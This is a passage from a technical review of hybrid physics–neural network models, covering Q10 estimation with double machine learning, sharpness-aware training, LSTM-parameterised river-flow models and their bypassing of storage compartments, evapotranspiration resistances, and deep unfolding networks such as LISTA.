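3. On separate data, subtract both predictions from the actual values.
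4. Regress the leftover log R on the leftover s. The slope is θ.

The subtraction removes b(X), because the average of log R for a given X is b(X) plus θ times the average of s. This leaves only the temperature differences that X does not predict, such as an unusually warm night for the season. Small errors in the first two models have little effect on the slope, so the method tolerates the distortions that regularisation introduces.

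Cohrs and colleagues tested this on simulated respiration with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, using real temperatures from Neustift in Austria. They generated 100 data sets at each of several sizes, up to 51,200 measurements. When the hybrid model's network received temperature as an input, the average estimate of Q₁₀ was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every size, and the estimates varied widely even with more data. Without temperature as an input, the estimates from ordinary joint training approached 1.5, and those from double machine learning did so with fewer measurements. Dropout made joint training greatly overestimate Q₁₀ on small data sets but barely affected double machine learning.

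On real night-time measurements, double machine learning gave about 1.4, and joint training without temperature gave about 1.3. Joint training with temperature gave about 2.8, with estimates between 2.5 and 3.5, so repeating the training would have suggested a fairly definite but probably wrong answer. The double machine learning result agrees with an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1, but that estimate also controlled for season and so relies on some of the same reasoning.

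Excluding temperature from B makes Q₁₀ identifiable, but it is an ecological assumption that the data cannot confirm. The choice of X also determines what Q₁₀ means. Cohrs and colleagues included humidity, so their estimate leaves out any effect that warmth has by drying the air. In the spring example, the missing term depends on x itself. Predicting x from x leaves no residual for the final regression, so double machine learning would give no estimate, which is arguably better than an estimate of 2.6.

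### Sharpness-aware training

Takeishi wanted a method that does not need a new penalty for every architecture, and reasoned that a network must be finely tuned to compensate for a wrong physical parameter. Small changes to the network's weights should then quickly spoil the fit, so training should favour flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

Each step first moves the network's weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

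φ̃ = φ + ρ∇_φL/‖∇_φL‖

It then computes the gradients for θ and φ at this worse point and uses them to update both from their original values. Standard sharpness-aware training would shift θ as well, but Takeishi does not, because a loss that is flat in θ means that the data do not determine θ. In a variant that also adjusts for the curvature of the loss, shifting θ too made the parameter error ten times larger on a pendulum task but made little difference on several others.

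Takeishi compared the basic method with a penalty on the network's weights and with a penalty on its function. The function penalty was the size of the network's output for the first three tasks below, and the gap to a physics-only model for the last two. The average errors in the physical parameters over five runs were:

| Task | Weight penalty | Function penalty | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
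| Pendulum angles | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum images | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

The wind tunnel data are real, and their error is relative to a published reference value. On a sixth task, which used real images of light passing through polarisers, sharpness-aware training also came slightly closer to the reference parameters than the function penalty did.

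For the pendulum angles, the function penalty gave the most accurate frequency, but its prediction error was about five times that of the other methods, so a user choosing a method by prediction error would have rejected it. The Duffing oscillator closely resembles the spring. Its equation contains a linear force αv and a cubic force −βv³, and the physical model includes only the linear one. The smallest network would therefore pull α away from its true value, which probably explains why the function penalty did poorly. Sharpness-aware training reduced the error in α by a factor of 14 without making predictions worse.

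There is no general reason for the flattest solution to have the true parameter. Flatness also depends on how the network represents a function. If a network's units pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the flatness but not the predictions. Takeishi derives a condition under which a related objective identifies the correct parameter, but does not establish when that condition holds, and says the method may not find the correct value. Takeishi adds that often no correct value exists, because correctness depends on what one believes about the process that generated the data.

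### Meta-learning across many systems

The remaining remedy uses data from many related systems, such as pendulums with different frequencies and amounts of friction. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) trains a hybrid model to predict one recording with the help of a few others from the same system. The model uses the other recordings to estimate likely values for the network's hidden variables, which stand for unmodelled influences such as friction. Learning from many small tasks in this way is a form of meta-learning.

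Ye and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the data determine these hidden variables up to a linear transformation. With d hidden variables, each described by a mean and a variance, the theorem requires at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different systems. The forced pendulum has three unmodelled quantities, so at least seven systems are needed. In the experiment, a measure of the correlation between the learned and true quantities passed 0.85 with seven systems and levelled off with eight or more.

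The mean squared errors in the physical parameters also fell, although the theorem covers only the network's variables. The comparison methods were a version of APHYNITY with an added encoder, and the autoencoder with a physics-only penalty:

| System | APHYNITY | Physics-only penalty | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pendulum | 0.070 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| Spreading and drifting heat | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
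| Double pendulum | 0.458 | 0.397 | 0.385 |

Training can still produce the same error in every system. Suppose it raises ω² by the same amount c for every pendulum, and the shared network adds a force that cancels the extra term, c times the sine of the angle. The predictions don't change, and the differences between the pendulums' values of ω² are right, but all the values are wrong. Only the assumed prior distribution of ω penalizes this solution, so the designer has to know roughly how the frequencies are distributed.

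Ye and colleagues also used the inferred parameters to predict the same pendulum's motion from a new starting position. All three methods had reconstructed the original recordings about equally well, with mean squared errors between 0.027 and 0.052. From new positions, the error was 0.069 for meta-learning and about 2 for the other two. The test does not require the true parameters, so it also works on real data, and it gave a similar result on videos of a real double pendulum. It can therefore detect a badly learned hybrid model that reconstruction would miss, but it would not detect a common offset in ω².

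## Neural networks that set the parameters of a physical model

A neural network can also set the parameters of a physical model instead of adding a term to it. The physical equations then compute every prediction. Most of the evidence on this design comes from river-flow prediction, where hydrologists disagree about whether the learned parameters still describe the land.

### From weather to parameters to river flow

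Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, used a storage model called SHM, a slightly altered version of HBV. Like HBV, it passes water through a series of stores, and it has eight parameters. When water enters the soil store, part of it moves on to deeper stores:

outflow = inflow · (s/s_max)^β

Here s is the water already in the soil, s_max is the soil's capacity and β sets the shape of the curve. If the soil holds 60 of a possible 100 millimetres and β is 2, 36 per cent of the new water moves on. A deeper store holding s millimetres releases s/k millimetres per day, so a large k means slow drainage.

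The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that can keep information over many time steps. It reads the daily rainfall, the temperature and the potential evapotranspiration, which is how much water the land would lose to the air if it never ran dry. It also reads 22 fixed attributes of the river basin. The LSTM has one output oⱼ for each parameter, and a formula converts this into a value within a permitted range:

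θⱼ = minⱼ + σ(oⱼ) · (maxⱼ − minⱼ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without these limits, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues could not get the LSTM to find parameters that gave a working model. Training compares computed and measured flow and sends gradients back through the storage equations to the weights of a single LSTM, which serves all the basins.

The eight parameters for each basin can be fixed or vary from day to day. Daily variation gives about 32,000 values per basin over the eleven years that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used for testing. There are physical reasons to let parameters vary, and hydrologists were fitting separate values for different seasons long before they used LSTMs.

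However, daily variation also removes most of the restrictions that a storage model imposes. For example, suppose a single store holding s millimetres of water releases s/k per day, and k can range from 1 to 500 days. When s is 50, the LSTM can produce any flow between 0.1 and 50 millimetres that day by choosing k. The total amount of water still limits the flow, but only loosely if another parameter rescales evaporation. The same kind of freedom made Q₁₀ unidentifiable when the network that set the base respiration also received the temperature.

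### Smooth maps and unmeasured variables

*Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences* (2023) makes the general case for combining networks with physical models in this way. It says that such models are easier to interpret and extrapolate better than purely data-driven ones, with similar accuracy and less training data.

Tsai, Feng and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration in *From calibration to parameter learning*, calling the method differentiable parameter learning. Hydrologists usually calibrate a model separately at each location, and neighbouring places with similar soil and climate can get very different parameters. Tsai and colleagues instead used satellite measurements of soil moisture to train one network to set the parameters of VIC, a widely used land-surface model, across the contiguous United States. To obtain gradients,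 they replaced VIC with a second neural network trained to imitate it.

The learned map of one parameter, which controls how readily rain runs off the surface, broadly followed the country's aridity and topography. A standard search algorithm that calibrated each location separately produced a map that looked random. This difference is limited evidence that the network's values are correct, because a smooth map can still have the wrong values everywhere. The network's inputs vary smoothly across the country, so its outputs tend to as well. Tsai and colleagues give this explanation for the smoothness, and found that the map was already smooth early in training.

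Their test on evapotranspiration, which was not in the training data, is more informative. They compared the modeled long-term average at each location with a separate satellite product. The correlation was 0.75 for the network's parameters and 0.69 for the separately calibrated ones. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which also accounts for errors in the size of the values, was 0.55 for the network's parameters and 0.38 for the separately calibrated ones. A perfect model has an NSE of 1, and a model that always predicts the average has an NSE of 0. Tsai and colleagues caution that the satellite product is not the truth and that no calibration method should be expected to find the most realistic parameters.

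For river flow, their version of VIC reached a median NSE of 0.44, compared with 0.32 for an earlier method of mapping basin attributes to parameters. An LSTM that predicted the flow directly reached 0.74. Feng and colleagues largely closed this gap in 2022 by letting an LSTM set the parameters of HBV. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues describe the resulting model as rivalling purely data-driven models in accuracy, with slightly better results when its parameters varied daily than when they were fixed. The model's evapotranspiration and baseflow (the part of a river's flow that comes from slowly draining groundwater) also agreed with independent data. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) cites this agreement as a possible route to greater interpretability. But Feng and colleagues had warned that such a flexible model might behave more like a variant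 of an LSTM than like a hydrological model.

The design now works at global scale. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, trained a network to set HBV's parameters using 4,746 river basins, then routed the computed flow down the world's rivers. They tested the model on 61 large rivers outside the training data. Its average error in yearly runoff was 32 millimetres for the 28 rivers least affected by people, compared with 62 and 75 for two established global models. It was also the only model that explained more than 40 per cent of the variation between these rivers in how the share of rainfall reaching them had changed over time.

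Ji and colleagues used the model to map changes in evapotranspiration and baseflow, and found shifts of up to about 20 per cent over 20 years. River gauges give some support to the evapotranspiration results, because over many years most of the rain that does not reach the river must have evaporated. The baseflow results are harder to check, since a gauge measures the total flow and not where the water came from.

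### A plausible model, a single bucket and a nonsensical one

If the storage model constrains the predictions, replacing it with a bad one should make them worse. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this on 669 of the 671 British river basins in a data set. They replaced SHM first with a single store, or bucket, and then with a deliberately nonsensical model in which rain enters the slow groundwater store, moves up through an intermediate store to the soil, and then reaches the river.

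They also compared the water in each model's soil store with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past weather and soil conditions. None of the models had used soil-moisture data in training. The median results were:

| Storage model | NSE for flow, fixed parameters | NSE for flow, daily parameters from LSTM | Soil-moisture correlation, daily parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
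| Nonsensical | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The plausible model was clearly the best with fixed parameters, which were calibrated separately for each basin, but the single bucket outperformed it with daily parameters. The nonsensical model with daily parameters also outperformed the fixed version of SHM in 60 per cent of the basins. An LSTM without any storage model scored 0.87. The pattern was similar in 60 basins chosen because people had altered their rivers very little and daily data were detailed enough to capture their flow.

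The storage models did impose one real restriction, since they cannot create or destroy water. In 44 basins, the hybrid of SHM and the LSTM did worse than predicting the average flow, compared with three for the LSTM alone. Most of the 44 were also among the worst for SHM by itself, which suggests errors in the rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can learn to correct for such errors, but a model that conserves water has to use the amounts it is given.

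The soil-moisture results weaken a common argument for these hybrids. SHM's soil store reached a correlation of 0.86, but the nonsensical model reached 0.85, so the high correlation is not good evidence that the store represents real soil. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the similar scores to rainfall and evaporation, which drive soil moisture and were inputs to every model. SHM with fixed parameters also scored 0.86, so the LSTM had not improved the soil store by this measure.

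Correlation also ignores scale. Dividing every value in the soil store by five would leave the correlation unchanged, so it cannot show whether the store's capacity is right. The comparison by Tsai and colleagues was stricter in this respect because NSE penalises values that are too large or too small, but it did not include a nonsensical model as a baseline.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues still saw some use for the physical part. In the hybrid with SHM, the amount of water in the soil store had a median correlation of 0.96 with the amount in SHM alone, so the LSTM was using this store much as intended. The hybrid also estimated soil moisture without any soil-moisture data. Other researchers had extracted soil moisture from an ordinary LSTM with a correlation of 0.90, but only by training an additional model on soil-moisture data.

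### Measuring the network's activity with entropy

Predictive accuracy cannot show how much the LSTM is compensating for a bad storage model. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured how much the LSTM's internal values vary, using entropy:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) describes how often each value x occurs. For a parameter scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the entropy is 0 if its values are spread evenly over the whole range, and log 0.1, or about −2.3, if they are spread evenly over a tenth of it. A parameter that never changes has an entropy of minus infinity. The idea is that a storage model's parameters need to change only to make up for errors in the model.

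Comparing the parameters directly would be misleading when the models have different numbers of parameters. An extra parameter that stays within a hundredth of its range can lower the total entropy by 4.6, even if it does nothing useful. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues instead compared the LSTMs' hidden states, the internal numbers from which an LSTM computes its outputs. Every LSTM in their main study had 64, each between −1 and 1. They could therefore also include an LSTM that predicts flow without a storage model.

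They first tested the method on artificial data from a single store with an outflow of S^β/k, where S is the water in the store. The store's three parameters were β = 1.2, k = 24 and an evaporation factor of 0.8. When the LSTM set the parameters of this same model, they stayed almost constant and matched the true values. When the model had an unnecessary fourth parameter, the LSTM set that parameter to zero. With the wrong outflow equation, the drainage parameter k varied over time, rising when the flow was low and falling when it was high. All the models fitted the data almost perfectly, so the wrong ones could be identified only by their internal behaviour.

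Any other β would have fitted the data just as well, provided k could change each day to compensate without leaving its permitted range. The LSTM probably found the true values because they are constant, and constants are easy for a network to produce. Noise in real data could make the preference for constants less reliable.

The LSTM without a storage model had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of the 671 British basins, while the hybrid with SHM had the lowest in only eight. The median entropies were −151 for the LSTM alone, −128 with the nonsensical model, −113 with SHM and −111 with the single bucket. The difference between the LSTM alone and the hybrid with SHM is about 0.6 per hidden state, roughly equivalent to making each state's spread 1.8 times as wide. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the storage models usually made prediction harder for the LSTM.

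### How the network bypasses a store

The nonsensical model's surprisingly low entropy makes sense given its parameters. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined one basin where this model had the lowest entropy of all. The soil store's capacity was 398.6 millimetres with fixed parameters, but it changed continually and averaged 83.5 millimetres when the LSTM set the parameters daily.

The changes in capacity followed the amount of water in the soil store. In this model, any water above the store's capacity flows straight out. If the store holds 80 millimetres, the LSTM sets the capacity to 80 and another 10 millimetres arrive, all 10 leave at once. If the LSTM keeps matching the capacity to the contents, the store never holds back new water, although it is still in the model's diagram.

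The LSTM bypassed the groundwater store in a different way. It adjusted the store's drainage parameter so that the water level stayed almost constant, which meant the store released water about as fast as it received it. The overall model then behaved like a single bucket with some added delay. This was a reasonable model of the basin, but quite different from the one the designers had specified.

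In the same basin, the LSTM similarly stopped using SHM's groundwater store and sent most of the water through the fast store. SHM had already predicted the flow well with fixed parameters, and the hybrid's predictions were only slightly better, so a plot of the flow would not have shown the change.

The soil's capacity kept its place in these models' equations, and raising it by hand on a given day would still hold back more water. But its value no longer described the soil, whose real capacity does not change each day to match its contents. Predictions for a different climate are also harder to interpret, because changing the weather changes the parameters the LSTM sets as well as the water entering the stores. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, call it "risky at best" to claim interpretability based on the prescribed model alone.

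### How far the entropy result goes

Entropy is an indirect measure, and a low value does not mean that the LSTM has left the physics intact. The nonsensical model had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids because its structure was easy to bypass. Nor does a high value mean that the physics has been overwritten. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tested a version of SHM in which only β varied daily, with the other seven parameters fixed. This version was closer to the original model and only slightly more accurate, yet its entropy was much higher than when all eight parameters varied. They suggest that the LSTM had to correct the whole model through one parameter. The parameter time series are therefore better evidence than entropy of what happened to a store.

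The referees Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang raised further objections in their published review of the 2025 preprint of *When physics gets in the way*. They pointed out that the LSTM in this design is meant to help the storage model, so asking whether the storage model helps the LSTM may be the wrong test. They also argued that physical constraints can be valuable for understanding soil moisture or evapotranspiration even if they do not improve flow predictions. Finally, they noted that the entropy might depend on the LSTM's design, such as its number of hidden states, and asked whether the results would hold for other networks.

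The final paper acknowledges several limits. It uses one data set, and its models are trained only on river flow. The models compared were equally accurate in the artificial examples but not across the British basins, which makes their entropies harder to compare there. These limits don't affect the detailed evidence that the LSTM bypassed stores, although that evidence comes from a single basin.

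*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang and Gupta, 2026) compares conceptual models and networks built from stores that conserve water, in 513 American river basins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the median score rose from 0.83 with one store to 0.89 with two, but only to 0.90 with five. River flow evidently contains too little information to determine what many separate stores are doing. Wang and Gupta also warn that stores labelled "snow" and "soil" may not represent snow and soil after being trained on flow.

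Evidence is mixed on whether these hybrids extrapolate better. Ji and colleagues cite work in which hybrids outperformed LSTMs on extreme events and in regions with few gauges. However, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that hybrid performance on extreme events was similar to that of an LSTM.

### Fixed parameters and better checks

Fixing the parameters over time prevents the bypass through a changing soil capacity. With fixed parameters, the NSE was 0.76 for SHM and 0.51 for the nonsensical model, so accuracy becomes a more useful test of the storage model. Ji and colleagues used only fixed parameters in the simpler of their two models, which treats each basin as a single unit.

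Fixed parameters can still be wrong. They can absorb numerical errors, as Song and colleagues found with HBV, and different parameter sets can fit the same flow. Designers can also restore much of the flexibility lost by fixing parameters. The HBV models used by Feng's and Ji's groups run 16 versions of the storage equations in parallel to represent differences within a basin. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that adding stores makes a physical model more like an LSTM.

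Checking a model against variables not used in training is still useful if researchers also test a deliberately wrong model and compare absolute amounts as well as correlations. If the wrong model does equally well, the agreement is little evidence for the physical structure. Including the extra measurements in training can be more useful, because they may rule out parameter values that fit the original target.

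### Two resistances in evapotranspiration

*Hybrid Modeling of Evapotranspiration* gives an example in which additional constraints made a clear difference. Water vapour leaving a plant first passes through small pores in the leaves and then through the air just above them. Physicists describe these obstacles as a surface resistance r_s and an aerodynamic resistance r_a. The study used neural networks to estimate both from weather and other measurements at forest and grassland sites. The Penman–Monteith equation then computed the evapotranspiration, expressed as a flow of energy:

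LE = (ΔA + ρc_p D/r_a) / (Δ + γ(1 + r_s/r_a))

A is the available energy, D is the dryness of the air, and Δ, ρ, c_p and γ are known properties of air and water vapour. This is one equation with two unknown resistances, r_a and r_s, so for almost any value of r_a, some value of r_s gives the measured LE.

The ambiguity can be severe. On a day at 20 degrees with 400 watts per square metre of available energy and fairly dry air (D = 1,000 pascals), r_a = 25 and r_s = 69 seconds per metre give about 270 watts per square metre, and so do r_a = 100 and r_s = 73. In these conditions the measurement constrains r_s quite well but provides almost no information about r_a.

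The study tried two remedies. One used existing theory to constrain r_a. The other trained the networks to also predict sensible heat, the heat that warms the air directly. Sensible heat crosses the aerodynamic resistance but does not pass through the leaf pores, so it provides separate information about r_a, just as measuring the current in the filter would separate the resistor's value from the capacitor's.

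All the hybrid models predicted the measured energy flows fairly well, explaining 82 to 89 per cent of the variance in the average daily cycle for grasslands and 70 to 80 per cent for forests. But the resistances were physically implausible unless a constraint was added. Either constraint made them plausible, and the two sets of estimates were consistent with each other. This is better evidence than agreement between repeated training runs, because one constraint came from theory and the other from additional measurements. Errors in the shared Penman–Monteith equation could still affect both sets in the same way.

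## Deep unfolding: turning an iterative algorithm into a network

Deep unfolding starts from an optimisation algorithm instead of a physical equation, and trains the numbers that control the algorithm's steps. Most of the theory concerns one algorithm, ISTA, and the network that Gregor and LeCun built from it in 2010.

### Sparse recovery and soft thresholding

Sparse recovery means finding a signal s with few nonzero entries from measurements x = Hs + noise, where H is a known matrix. For example, s might be a sharp image of a few stars, and H might blur it and reduce its resolution. There are usually fewer measurements than unknowns, so infinitely many signals fit the data, and sparsity is the criterion for choosing among them. Searching for the signal with the fewest nonzero entries takes too long in large problems. The usual objective penalises the sum of the absolute values instead:

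F(s; x) = ½‖x − Hs‖² + ρ‖s‖₁

The number ρ sets how strongly sparsity counts against fitting the data.

Gradient descent works on the first term but not on the second, which has a kink wherever an entry is zero. ISTA, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, handles the second term with a proximal operator, which moves a point towards low values of a penalty while keeping it close to where it was. For a single number y and the penalty τ|z|, this means minimising ½(z − y)² + τ|z|. If z is positive, the slope is z − y + τ, which is zero at z = y − τ. That solution is positive only if y is greater than τ. The negative case mirrors this one, and for any y between −τ and τ the minimum is at zero. The result is soft thresholding:

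soft(y, τ) = y − τ if y > τ; 0 if −τ ≤ y ≤ τ; y + τ if y < −τ

One iteration of ISTA takes a gradient step of size μ on the first term and then applies soft thresholding to every entry:

s ← soft(s + μHᵀ(x − Hs), μρ)

*Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni, 2025) gives the standard condition for convergence as μ ≤ 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH.

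### What training a step size can gain

With one unknown, H = 1, x = 3 and ρ = 1, the function to minimise is ½(3 − s)² + |s|, and its minimum is at s = 2. Starting from s = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the gradient step gives 1.5 and soft thresholding subtracts 0.5, leaving 1. The next two iterations give 1.5 and 1.75, and each later one halves the remaining distance to 2. With a step size of 1, the gradient step gives 3 and soft thresholding subtracts 1, so the first iteration reaches the minimum.

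Each iteration here multiplies the distance to the answer by 1 − μ. A network with one layer outputs 2μ, so training it to output 2 gives μ = 1. The step size 1/L is also 1, so finding this value doesn't require training data.

Larger problems are harder because no single step size suits every direction. If HᵀH has eigenvalue 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step size of 1 removes all the error in the first direction but only a tenth of it in the second. A sequence of different step sizes can do better, such as the Chebyshev steps known from classical theory for smooth quadratic problems. Training can search for a sequence that suits the data and the number of layers.

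### LISTA

Multiplying out the ISTA step gives

s ← soft(W₁x + W₂s, β), with W₁ = μHᵀ, W₂ = I − μHᵀH and β = μρ

This already has the form of a neural network layer, with two weight matrices and a simple nonlinear function. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) kept the formula but trained W₁, W₂ and a separate threshold for each entry of s, instead of computing them from H, μ and ρ. They called the network LISTA, for learned ISTA.

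In their application, the columns of H are small image patterns, and s lists how much of each pattern an image patch contains. Each row of ISTA's W₁ measures how well the patch matches one pattern. The off-diagonal entries of W₂ are −μ times the overlap between two patterns, so an active pattern suppresses others that resemble it. If an edge in the patch nearly matches two patterns, this suppression lets one of them represent the edge.

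ISTA computes W₁ and W₂ from H, so anyone can check them against it. LISTA learns both matrices without requiring them to match H, although later convergence theory partly restores that link. With 400 patterns of 10 by 10 pixels, H has 40,000 entries, while LISTA has 200,400 trainable numbers, of which 160,000 are in W₂. Gregor and LeCun used the same matrices in every layer. Monga and colleagues describe later changes, including separate matrices for each layer, as "a slight departure" from the original algorithm. In a seven-layer network, separate matrices would raise the count to 1.4 million.

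For each training patch, Gregor and LeCun computed the best s with a conventional solver and trained LISTA to reproduce it. They compared the result with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum. The squared errors were:

| Number of patterns | FISTA, one iteration | LISTA, one iteration | LISTA, three iterations | LISTA, seven iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
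| 400 | 22 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one LISTA iteration with 100 patterns, and 35 with 400. Gregor and LeCun summarised this as a speed-up of roughly 20 times for approximate solutions. Counting iterations favours LISTA somewhat, because with 400 patterns, multiplying by a full W₂ takes 160,000 multiplications, while applying H and then Hᵀ takes 80,000.

They also forced about 80 per cent of the entries in W₂ to stay at zero, choosing those that were smallest in the classical matrix. The error rose only from about 1.6 to 2.0, so the classical matrix was still a good guide to which connections mattered, even though the trained values could differ from it.

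The speed-up is possible because LISTA only has to work for patches like those in its training data, whereas ISTA works for any x. LISTA also lacks ISTA's guarantee of converging to the optimal solution, and Gregor and LeCun warned that running it for more iterations than it was trained for might not get it there. They reported that their second network, based on coordinate descent, needed a tenth of the original algorithm's computation to reach the same approximation error. Over many iterations, however, it did worse than the original when training started from random matrices. Starting from the classical matrices improved it considerably.

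### Four choices of what to learn

LISTA is one of several ways to unfold an algorithm. Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish four, according to what is trainable:

| Trainable part | Example | Interpretability claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Solver settings | Step sizes for setting a base station's antennas | Full, since each layer is a step of the original algorithm |
| Parameters of the objective | LISTA | Partial, since each layer is a recognisable step but may belong to a different problem |
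| A correction term | A rescaled update for sharing power between transmitters | Largely preserved, since the original update is still there |
| Whole neural modules | DeepSIC, which separates the overlapping signals of several users | Limited to the estimates that pass between layers |

The choice also affects where else the network can be used. Step sizes trained for one number of antennas can often work for another without retraining, because the algorithm's formula does not depend on the number. LISTA's matrices have fixed dimensions and incorporate a particular H, so changing the measuring device generally requires retraining. However, learning more of the algorithm removes the need for an accurate objective. DeepSIC replaces each update with a small network, and can learn to separate signals that do not obey the linear model behind the original algorithm.

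The claim for correction terms deserves some caution. If C is the classical update, the layer computes

s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = C(s⁽ᵏ⁾) + Δ(s⁽ᵏ⁾, x)

where a neural network supplies Δ. This is the additive hybrid model again. A flexible enough Δ can cancel any part of C, and the formula does not limit its size. In the power-sharing example, the networks supply two numbers, a and b, and replace a classical weight w with aw + b. If a came out near zero, the classical calculation would still be in the layer but would hardly affect the result. Someone who wants to call such a network interpretable should therefore measure how large the correction is after training.

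For neural modules, interpretability depends on whether each layer's output is a better estimate than the one before. The architecture does not ensure this improvement, so it depends on how the network is trained.

### Training losses and the outputs between layers

Let eₖ be the average error of layer k's output on the training data, in a network with K layers. Shlezinger and colleagues describe three losses:

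- The end-to-end loss is e_K, the error of the final output alone.
- The multi-iteration loss is a weighted sum of all the errors, for instance with weights log(1 + k), which give later layers more influence.
- The sequential loss trains the first layer to reduce e₁, then usually freezes it and trains the second to reduce e₂, and so on.

In the scalar example with two layers and step sizes μ₁ and μ₂, the final distance from the answer is 2(1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂), so the end-to-end loss is zero if either step size is 1. If μ₂ = 1, the training data do not restrict μ₁, which is equifinality inside an algorithm. For example, μ₁ could be 3. The first layer would then take s from 0 to 6, farther from the answer than it started, and the second layer would still bring it to 2. The other two losses both give μ₁ = 1. The first layer then reaches the answer, so μ₂ could have any positive value.

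In Shlezinger and colleagues' view, sequential training is the closest of the three methods to ordinary descent, while the multi-iteration loss leaves the middle layers some freedom. Supervising every layer also takes computation. *Structure-Preserving Correction Learning for Sparse Bayesian Inference in Brain Source Imaging* (2026) adds the errors of five randomly chosen intermediate layers to the final loss at each training step, partly to reduce drift in the intermediate estimates.

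In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) trained a ten-layer LISTA on small greyscale photographs, using solutions from 10,000 iterations of ISTA as targets, and examined the outputs between layers. The final output was accurate, but the distance to the solution hardly changed across the intermediate layers and then dropped at the end. The sum of absolute values, which ISTA is supposed to reduce, also barely changed between the first and ninth layers, so it would have been a mistake to read those layers as successive estimates of the solution.

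Training the layers one at a time gave a similar pattern, which suggests that the sequential loss can't be relied on to make the intermediate outputs meaningful. Hadou and colleagues instead required each layer to bring its output at least 5 per cent closer to the solution on average. The constrained network was just as accurate at the end, and its estimates improved gradually. When they exempted only the first layer, that layer's output moved away from the solution. When they added noise to the input images, the constrained network's error also grew much more slowly than ordinary LISTA's.

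Their second test, on filling in the missing centre of a face photograph, was less clear-cut. The images improved from layer to layer even without constraints, but the penalty term in the objective rose and fell, so the unconstrained layers were not steadily solving the stated problem. Images that improve with each layer are therefore weak evidence that a network follows its original algorithm.

A constraint that holds on average can still fail for a particular input. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that if each layer satisfies its constraint with probability 1 − δ, the probability guaranteed for all K layers can fall as low as (1 − δ)ᴷ, which is about 60 per cent for ten layers and δ = 0.05. The paper proves that the output can still approach the solution despite occasional failures, because later layers shrink the errors that earlier ones introduced.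 However, it guarantees only that the output approaches a region around the solution, not the solution itself.

### The true signal or the minimum of the objective

The designer also has to choose a training loss. Supervised training compares the network's output with the true signal. Unsupervised training uses the original objective F as the loss, so it needs no true signals.

Supervised and unsupervised training can give different step sizes. In the scalar example, suppose the measurement of 3 was exact, so the true signal is 3. The minimum of the objective is 2, because the penalty pulls the answer towards zero. A one-layer network outputs 2μ, so unsupervised training gives μ = 1 and supervised training gives μ = 1.5. The larger step makes up for the shrinkage only at this depth, since applying the same layer again would take the output from 3 down to 1.5.

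Nagahisa and colleagues found the same difference in simulations with 300 unknowns, 210 measurements and up to 120 layers, training only the step sizes. Networks trained without supervision reached nearly the same solution as ISTA in fewer iterations. Networks trained with supervision recovered the true signals more accurately than ISTA but did not minimise the objective. Step sizes learned with supervision therefore affect the algorithm's answer as well as how fast it gets there.

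The result was different for a related algorithm that penalises the number of nonzero entries. Its objective has many local minima, and both kinds of training led to better ones than the untrained algorithm found. The two kinds were about equally accurate under the training conditions, but with much noisier measurements or many more nonzero entries, supervised training did far worse than no training. ISTA's trained step sizes still worked well under similar changes, whichever loss was used to train them.

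### Thirty parameters against millions

Shlezinger and colleagues compared all four choices on robust principal component analysis, which splits a data matrix into a simple background and a sparse set of outliers. In a video from a fixed camera, for example, the background hardly changes between frames, while moving people affect only some of the pixels. The model is

X = LRᵀ + ΨY

where L and R are narrow matrices that describe the background, Y is sparse and Ψ is a known transform. In the simulations, X was 1,000 by 1,000, L and R had five columns each, and a tenth of the entries in the sparse part were nonzero.

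The algorithm alternates between finding the outliers, by subtracting the current background from the data and soft-thresholding the remainder, and updating L and R with gradient steps. Cai, Liu and Yin had already unfolded a version of this algorithm in *Learned Robust PCA* (2021) by training its thresholds and step sizes. Shlezinger and colleagues' version has one threshold and two step sizes per layer, so ten layers have 30 trainable parameters. Their network with correction terms has about 3 million, and the one with neural modules has about 10 million. The fourth network trains a separate Ψ in each layer along with the solver settings, and also has about 10 million parameters if each Ψ is a full matrix.

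They first trained each layer in sequence and then trained the whole network end to end. In a separate test on the 30-parameter network, this combination worked best. End-to-end training alone worked poorly even with so few parameters, and the multi-iteration loss only partly solved the problem.

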